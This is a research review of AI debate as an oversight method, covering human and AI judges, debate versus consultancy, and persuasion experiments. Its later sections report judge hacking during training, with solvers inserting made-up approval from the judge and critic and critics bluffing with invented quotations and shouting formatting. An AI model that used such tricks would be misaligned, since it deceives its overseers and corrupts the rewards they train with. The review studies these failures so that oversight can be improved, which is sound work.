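Debate is supposed to protect the judge because an opponent can point out a bad argument. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side and left the other side's turns unchanged, so they contained no reply to the added jargon or fallacy. In a live debate, an honest opponent could have told the judge that one outburst doesn't make someone a criminal. The 8.6 points measure the effect of unanswered rhetoric, and a good reply might reduce it.

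The researchers also tested every manipulated debate on six AI judges before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if the manipulation had moved at least one AI judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and jargon or length in general may have a smaller effect.

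This selection is fairly realistic for AI debate, though, because training also reinforces whatever wins. Debaters trained on human verdicts would learn what works on people, and might find something stronger than manipulations chosen for their effect on AI models. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which technique to use, so the experiment shows that the techniques can work, but not whether trained debaters would discover them.

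### Noticing the manipulation

People were poor at detecting the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

The participants who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they identified the side after reaching a verdict, so having rejected it may have made them more inclined to call it biased.

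Recognizing the manipulation may have reduced the influence of rhetoric, but it did not make people better at finding the culprit. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others were right 51% of the time. The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so a judge who marks down every manipulated argument will reject true accusations as well as false ones. To do better, judges would have to assess the reasons separately from the jargon.

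Knowledge and confidence did not protect participants either. Those who said they were familiar with the type of bias in their debate followed it just as often as those who were not. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, against 58% of those who knew them little, although this difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many the researchers tested. Participants who rated their certainty 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

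Of the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nearly all of this advantage came from the necklace story, where dents in the carpet pointed to the real thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the others. In the remaining two stories, hardly anyone mentioned it.

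Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help when the decisive clue was physical but might mislead them when it was not, so the 77% figure does not mean that this instruction would make them more accurate in general. Reasoning from physical evidence also did not protect people from rhetoric, since those who did so still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time. One participant who accused the colonel called the side against him, which Liu and colleagues had made longer, "more persuasive" because it mentioned his large pockets.

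### Speaking first

Speaking order was associated with a larger difference in accuracy than any of the manipulations. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

How much of this gap was due to speaking order is hard to tell, because Liu and colleagues kept the same order throughout each story. The true side always spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in the other two, about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. Accuracy would differ in the same way if order had no effect but the first two cases were easier to solve.

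However, the evidence on difficulty suggests that the quarterback and necklace stories were the harder pair. On the 5-Minute Mystery website, 82% of readers' votes on the culprit were "guilty" for the quarterback story and 58% for the necklace story, compared with 88% for the trophy story and 66% for the briefcase story. The AI judges also did better on the second pair. In the unaltered debates, they were right in 8 of 12 verdicts on that pair, where the true side spoke second, and in 5 of 12 on the first pair, where it spoke first. Neither comparison is exact, because the website's readers saw more than the debate and 24 AI verdicts are very few. But together they make it likely that speaking first helped with human judges. To find out how much, researchers would have to run each debate in both orders.

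Speaking second can be an advantage when the judge is an AI. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, before a single AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they took turns speaking. The second speaker would have won about half of these if order made no difference, but won far more than half in all but one pairing. The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not test whether speaking order made the judge less accurate.

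The opposite results might reflect a difference between people and AI models, but the debates also differed. The second speaker had the last word in both experiments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, that speaker could read and answer the first speaker's latest argument, while in Liu and colleagues' it could respond only to a fixed summary of the opponent's claim. Liu and colleagues' first speaker also introduced the whole case to a judge who knew nothing about it, and human judges may have fitted everything they read later into that first account.

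The favoured speaking position can change again when there is no separate judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI agents of different ability took turns discussing a question and settled it by majority. The strongest agent had 21 percentage points more influence on the answer when it spoke first than last. Debate designers therefore can't assume that a particular position has the advantage.

Experiments can prevent the order of arguments from favouring either answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both debaters write each round at the same time, then made a second version of every debate with the arguments in the opposite order. A judge may still favour whichever side comes first, but true and false answers benefit equally. Rhetoric is harder to balance because the debaters choose it themselves. Even if both sides learn to use it, one may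 use it better.

### Persuading with facts

Adding another reason produced the largest of the four estimates in the detective experiment, and research on political persuasion suggests why this tactic might work. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 UK adults who talked with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues, with no opposing debater. The researchers measured participants' agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

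The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with instructions to use particular techniques. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence increased the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Adapting the message to the individual added only about half a point.

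Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. This makes argument quality harder to distinguish from persuasive force. Good arguments often contain plenty of evidence, so it is sensible to give weight to evidence, but a listener who can't check the claims may respond to how many there are, whether or not they are true.

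The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. A newer version of the same model was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and its accurate share was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

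The falsehoods in this trade-off look like a by-product of producing so much information, rather than a sign that false claims are more convincing than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The trade-off is not inevitable, since one training method made models more accurate without measurably changing how persuasive they were.

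This is partly reassuring for AI debate, because if false claims have no special power, an honest debater can compete by offering true ones. But an honest debater is limited to the facts and may face an opponent who never runs out of invented evidence. The detective debates forbade invented facts, and the political conversations had no opposing debater to challenge them, so neither experiment tested how a judge responds when one side makes two dozen claims and the other has time to refute only a few.

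### One debate per person

Each judge in the detective experiment assessed only one debate, apart from a short practice round. The verdicts therefore show judges' susceptibility to rhetoric in a single debate, but not whether they would have become easier or harder to sway after a hundred.

Hackenburg and colleagues returned to some of their participants after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on their opinion about a particular political issue remained. This does not show any loss of judgment, because someone can keep a new opinion about housing or immigration and still assess the next argument as well as before.

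Liu and colleagues came closest to studying repeated exposure when they asked participants how much experience they had judging debates. Those with more experience were no more accurate. Participants with moderate experience chose the manipulated side somewhat more often than those with very little or a great deal, but this pattern could easily have arisen by chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because people who choose to judge debates may differ from others to begin with.

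## When hearing the opposing side improves human judgment

Nobody answered the added rhetoric in the detective debates. The case for human judges depends largely on how much an opponent's answers help, which researchers have studied by comparing people who hear both sides of a question with people who hear one side or neither. Early experiments with short debates found no benefit. Later ones did, although part of the benefit depended on how the researchers set up the task.

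### Stories the judge cannot read

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported two experiments in 2022, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Both used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Judges had 90 seconds to skim the text, and the debates went no further than a single refutation.

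Michael and colleagues, who later used the same collection, suggest two reasons why these debates did not help. The judges may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments, so they had little reason to listen to the debaters. Also, a debater who knows the exchange will stop after one reply can risk a false claim that a second reply would expose.

Their own experiment changed both conditions. The judges never saw the full story and could continue the debate as long as they liked, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

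Under these rules, debate beat consultancy by 84% to 74%. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the two procedures were equally good. Consultancy began partway through the study, after the group of judges had changed somewhat, and the result was only just statistically significant after adjusting for differences between judges.

Consultancy failed mainly because the judge could not tell what evidence was missing. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge did not get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence.

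The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor opponent, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters. Judges were also right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy did well here because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and it isn't safe to rely on that weakness as AI systems improve.

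Judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 of the human debates, and the researchers read each transcript to find out why. In 46% of these debates the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. The researchers blamed rhetoric or style in only two (8%). The true number may be higher, because successful rhetoric is hard to spot from a transcript. In the detective experiment, only 30% of people could identify the manipulated side.

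### More persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters, which earlier work with GPT-4 had not. The debates again used QuALITY stories that the judges could not read. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a language model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

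These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate run, people who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time. That run used a different set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over unaided guessing is approximate. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy, which surprised the researchers because judges could use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

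The paper's title refers to a further experiment, which used AI judges. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 AI debaters of varying strength and rated each by how often it won. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The more persuasive the debater, the more often the judge picked the true answer. With consultants, however, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

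Selecting for persuasive arguments helped both honest and dishonest debaters, but helped the honest ones more. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and the story usually contains better quotations for the true answer. Among consultants, the dishonest ones gained more. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier training to be helpful and honest. The models already argued well for correct answers, so choosing the best of many drafts mostly improved their arguments for incorrect ones.

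The evidence that judges are more accurate with more persuasive debaters is much weaker for people than for AI models. In one smaller test, with 519 verdicts on 32 questions, human judges did worse with debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than they had with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend. But they did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, although AI judges had rated their persuasiveness very differently, so people and AI models are not persuaded by quite the same things. Three debaters are also too few to show that human accuracy would keep rising as debaters became more persuasive.

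### Judges who already have an opinion

People rarely have opinions about science-fiction stories they have not read, but the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* already had views on its topic, COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. They assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. The judges gave a verdict on each claim before and after following either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. In both procedures, the AI systems had reference sources to cite.

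Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, which could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but consultancy lowered it by seven points among mainstream judges and raised it by five among sceptics.

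In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judges started with weaker opinions. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person judged one debate or consultancy.

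Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's low starting point exaggerates its gain, because they would have reached about 50% by ignoring the debate and tossing a coin. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain why the final 57.6% is higher than 50% or the consultancy group's 48.8%. Looking at who changed their minds gives better evidence.

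### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

The published percentages in these two experiments imply the following numbers of changed verdicts.

| Experiment | Procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
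| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After the debate, people abandoned few of their right answers, whereas they would have abandoned about half if they had chosen by coin toss. They were about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. After a consultancy in the second experiment, they changed right and wrong answers about equally often.

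Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of wrong answers as debate did. Debate's advantage was that people kept more of the right answers they started with.

Hearing both sides could improve judgment by helping judges tell when they should change their minds, or simply by making them less likely to change them. The COVID-19 experiment allows a comparison because the researchers recorded whether the consultant supported or opposed the judge's first answer. In a debate, someone always opposes that answer, so the closest match is a consultancy in which the consultant also opposed it.

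When a consultant argued against the judge's first answer and nobody replied, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. In debates, where a second debater defended the judge's first answer, judges switched 45% of the time if the opposing debater was right and 15% of the time if that debater was wrong. The defense prevented many switches to wrong answers, but also many switches to correct ones.

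Signal detection theory can separate the two effects if a switch is treated as accepting the case against one's first answer. Discrimination, d′, was about 0.65 without a reply and 0.9 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Response bias, c, changed much more, from about −0.3 to 0.6. Debate clearly made these judges more cautious about switching, but there is weaker evidence that it made them better at knowing when to switch. The caution was useful because 63% of their first answers were right.

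But caution cannot explain the whole benefit. Most people in the supersonic-aircraft experiment started with the wrong answer, so if they had only become reluctant to switch, most would have stayed wrong.

### An adviser who is usually right

Consultancy penalizes trust, since a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right only half the time. People usually expect the AI systems they use to be right more often than that, so the practical alternative to debate may be to accept whatever the system says.

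Recchia and colleagues used this as their standard. They gave 192 people questions on surgery, two areas of law and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Everyone could chat with a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone, and the group that had not read the arguments was significantly less accurate.

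In the extended version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues report one encouraging result from this preliminary experiment. Reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Those questions matter most for supervision, because a judge who helps only when the model is already right adds nothing. But the two-sided procedure had no overall advantage.

Their main experiment replaced the two-sided arguments with online research. Some participants also received questions written by the model to guide their research, but these gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. Access to outside evidence does not protect judges from being misled if they mainly find support for what the system has already told them.

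Recchia and colleagues tested only simple procedures, and they caution that the results are weak evidence about more elaborate ones. The two-sided arguments in the preliminary experiment included no replies, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false case. In this respect, the arguments resembled double consultancy more than a full debate.

The same paper also re-examines *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), which found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on questions of factual knowledge, the conversations that led to right answers were shorter, with an average of 4.5 messages from the person instead of 5.6, and people did best when they sent no messages at all.

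Recchia and colleagues propose an explanation in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can work well even if people cannot assess arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest, which gives 65% accuracy, and the model is right 75% of the time. With this strategy, their combined accuracy is 82.5% (30% + 0.75 × 70%). Once the model is right 99% of the time, however, the person adds only 0.3 percentage points.

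The length of the conversations does not prove this explanation, since people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in Bowman and colleagues' reading-comprehension task. But the reanalysis shows why a team doing better than its members alone is not necessarily evidence of good judgment.

Debate makes it harder for judges to simply accept what the AI system tells them. When two copies of the same model disagree, the judge has to find some difference between their cases. The judge may still rely on the wrong kind of difference, such as a more confident tone.

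### What the gains depend on

Debate helped most clearly in the experiments with science-fiction stories, where the debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Such a judge can learn a great deal from a few well-chosen sentences. Kenton and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found that debate did not reliably beat answering the question directly when the debaters had no such private information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, nobody hid a text from the judges, but most of them knew little about the subject and the debaters knew much more, which may have had the same effect.

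The judge also needs some way to check what the debaters say. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debates. With only the quotations and no arguments, the judges were more accurate than in normal debates, so the debaters' own prose was, on balance, helping the false side. Khan and colleagues did not repeat this test with people, but 81% of the human judges who filled in a questionnaire reported relying mostly on quotations.

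Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell. This limits how far the 88% figure applies to real supervision, because a research proposal or a forecast may not come with a text that settles the matter.

The debates about supersonic aircraft used a different constraint. Each debater had to defend a broad position as well as a specific answer, so that the two sides would not drift into agreement. The debater who claimed that the United States had given up on supersonic flight also had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, which allowed the opponent to bring up Concorde. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could have admitted that Concorde existed and disputed only what the American government did about it. The rule probably made false answers easier to refute.

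Debaters of equal skill matter too. In the story experiments, the honest side's own mistakes were the most common reason for a wrong verdict in a debate. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Their tournament gives a rough idea of what a difference in skill could do. It used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a debater rated D points above its opponent should win with probability:

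P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The best GPT-4-Turbo debater was rated 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater was rated −60, a 201-point gap at which the stronger debater should win about 76% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo argued against itself, the AI judge also chose the true answer 76% of the time. Defending the true answer therefore helped about as much as being the stronger model. If GPT-3.5 had defended the truth against GPT-4-Turbo, the two advantages would have roughly cancelled out. This is only an estimate, because the ratings and the accuracy figure come from different debates. None of these experiments deliberately gave people a weak honest debater and a strong dishonest one.

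Finally, judges who start with low accuracy have more room to improve. In the supersonic-aircraft experiment, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people whose general belief about the topic was false, and from 62% to 70% among those whose general belief was true. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself. But for training AI systems, the final accuracy is what matters, because judges who are right 44% of the time still reward the dishonest debater more often than the honest one.

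### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

A developer could try to avoid bad verdicts by discarding the ones that judges are unsure about. Among the debates that people only read in Khan and colleagues' study, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence would have kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

Keeping only high-confidence verdicts would also have raised accuracy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In a combined sample that included people who judged alone and people who later joined a panel, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were correct. Accuracy was 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% for those with at least 85, though only 28% of verdicts met that higher threshold. In the detective study, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

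The two results are compatible if confidence can be a good guide to accuracy in some debates but not in others. It is a good guide when whatever makes judges feel sure also tends to make them right, as a genuine quotation that contradicts one side can. In the detective debates, both sides had a plausible reading of the facts, so judges who felt sure may have been responding to the speaking order or the added rhetoric. In the science debates, prior knowledge may also have played a part, since some people could have been both confident and right because they had heard of Concorde. Nobody has tested these explanations directly, and the studies differed in many other ways.

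High confidence was not a fully reliable sign that a judge was right. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. Among people who judged science debates alone, those with a false general belief were right much less often than those with a true one, but ended up slightly more confident on average (70 against 66 out of 100), so filtering judgments by confidence would not have removed their errors.

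An increase in confidence is an even less reliable sign that judgment has improved. In that experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy, while debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured the accuracy of judges' confidence ratings with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a person who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their ratings after consultancies were less accurate than if they had always answered "50%". Before developers use confidence to filter verdicts, they would need to check it on debates of the same kind with known answers.

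### Better verdicts from an unchanged judge

All these experiments measure how often people reach the right verdict in the debate they have just followed, not whether people become better or worse at assessing arguments. Some used the same judges many times, but their main results compare procedures rather than the same judge's earlier and later performance.

Another part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to testing what people retain after a debate. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban might have to decide whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, a difference that could be due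 to chance. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that they had learned something about supersonic aircraft, not that they could judge the next debate better.

In the model with two weights, better arguments can keep the honest side's win rate high even if the judge gets worse. The original judge chose the honest side 82% of the time when that side had better reasons but a less persuasive style. Suppose the honest debater learns to expose the opponent's mistakes, which raises q from 1 to 1.5. The honest side then wins 92% of the time, even though the judge has not changed.

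Now suppose the judge's weights have also drifted as before, from 2 to 1.5 for quality and from 0.5 to 1.0 for style. With the better arguments, the honest side still wins 78% of the time, close to the original judge's starting accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a four-point drop and might not notice that the judge's weight on style had doubled.

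## What happens when debaters are trained against a judge who does not change

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a judge has got worse when the judge has not changed. This happens when training leads debaters to make more of the kinds of argument that the judge has always misjudged.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong answers that contain a clumsy error, and 80% of wrong answers whose error is well hidden. Early in training, a model produces 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and 45 of the wrong ones contain clumsy errors while 5 contain well-hidden ones. The judge accepts 13 of the wrong answers and gives the correct verdict on 82 of the 100. Because training rewards every answer the judge accepts, well-hidden errors become more common. Once 45 of the 50 wrong answers have well-hidden errors, the judge accepts 37 of the 50 and gives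 only 58 correct verdicts, even though its acceptance rate for each kind of answer has not changed.

This is judge hacking, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone or know anything about the judge.

### Training with and without a critic

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The researchers knew the answers, so they could tell when the judge was wrong, but the model being trained never saw the answers.

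In the version without debate, the model acts as a solver and writes a solution. The frozen judge reads it and decides, eight times independently, whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight gives 0.75. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acts as a critic and argues against the solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, or 0.25 in this example. Both roles are trained together. A third version replaces the judge with software that compares the solver's answer with the true one, to show how well training works without the judge's mistakes.

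The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the correct answers:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

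TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A judge that accepts nearly everything can have high accuracy, but its MCC will be low. In the example with the hidden errors, MCC falls from 0.65 to 0.21.

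Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The solver's accuracy improved at first, then declined. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers:

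(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage makes a gain of about two points sound large. It also depends on a single training run with true answers. The figure would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

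They consider it more important that accuracy lasted as training continued, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so does not know when to stop training.

### How the solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, the solver began adding comments written as if they came from the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

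In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The problem asks in how many different orders the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The solver answered 2⁷ = 128, reasoning that each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not still be on the pile. But it assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch, although the secretary might already have typed it or might receive it later in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. The solver followed its wrong answer with made-up approval from the critic and the judge, including the words "Easy win". The real judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted it.

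During the debaters' training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because the judge was frozen, the cause had to be the text it was reading. In a person, the same change would look like tiredness or a loss of interest.

Having the judge compare answers did not prevent hacking either. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver learned to hack the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions shown side by side than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

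When models trained on only a fifth of the problems, their skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their skill at mathematics did. The researchers think this may be because the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Systematic errors are therefore especially useful to a model in training, which can learn them once and exploit them on other problems.

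### Critics can hack the judge too

Adding a critic exposes the judge to a second source of misleading arguments. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. In an article about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained an "irrefutable flaw".

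Kenton and colleagues solved this problem by limiting critics to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising them for going over. All three limits kept training stable, though critics with 150 words were more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a word limit may not leave a critic room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

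Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The critic was told either to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics behaved the same way under both instructions, because attacking a solution always earned more reward.

The researchers do not require the critic to be honest. They keep only the solver after training, so a critic that exaggerates can still be useful if it forces the solver to give answers that withstand criticism. Debate training can therefore produce a good solver while the judge reads many bad arguments.

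A critic that can identify the correct verdict also won't necessarily persuade the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict.

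Letting the solver reply to the critic in an extra round of debate helped when the judge was weaker, but made no difference with the stronger judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The solver's reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

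With the reply, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the stronger judge's but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues call this decline "judge degradation", but in this report it counts as judge hacking because the judge was frozen.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design but easier problems, most of which the solver could answer before training. The solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen at once if training compares a solver's attempts with one another. A judge that rejects most right answers will still steer the solver towards them if it rejects wrong answers even more often, so the solver's improvement does not prove that the judge is reliable.

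### Judges that trust the critic

Critics can more easily persuade a judge that does not check their claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One debater proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings. In the other two it made no clear difference, and the judges did less of their own checking with a critic present. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

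Even a judge that benefits from a critic may rely on it too heavily. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al., 2026) compared judges' verdicts when the critic was right and when it was wrong. In one pairing of Qwen models that gained from debate, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Part of this difference probably arose because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's view.

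These critics had no incentive to mislead, and the experiments involved no training. A critic trained to win could learn to exploit a judge's tendency to agree with it.

### How fast a judge is hacked

Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) tested whether hacking depends on the gap in ability between the two or only on how good the judge is.

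Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using the approval of a frozen judge as the reward. There was no debate. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and judge, including these three, in which judges from the same family supervised the smaller model:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers accepted, before and after training | Answers actually right, before and after |
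|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When the model was trained with the smallest of these judges, it became much worse at mathematics, even though the judge approved everything it wrote. Rewarding the model according to the true answers did not clearly improve it either, so the judges do not explain why it failed to improve. However, training with the weaker judges made the model worse, which did not happen when the true answers set the reward.

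Some of the accepted errors were very simple. One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people. The model correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but it added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Wang compared the smaller model trained against the 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger model trained against the 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its model but was fooled sooner, after about 26 training steps instead of 90. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined how long a judge lasts. A judge counted as fooled when it accepted about half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected.

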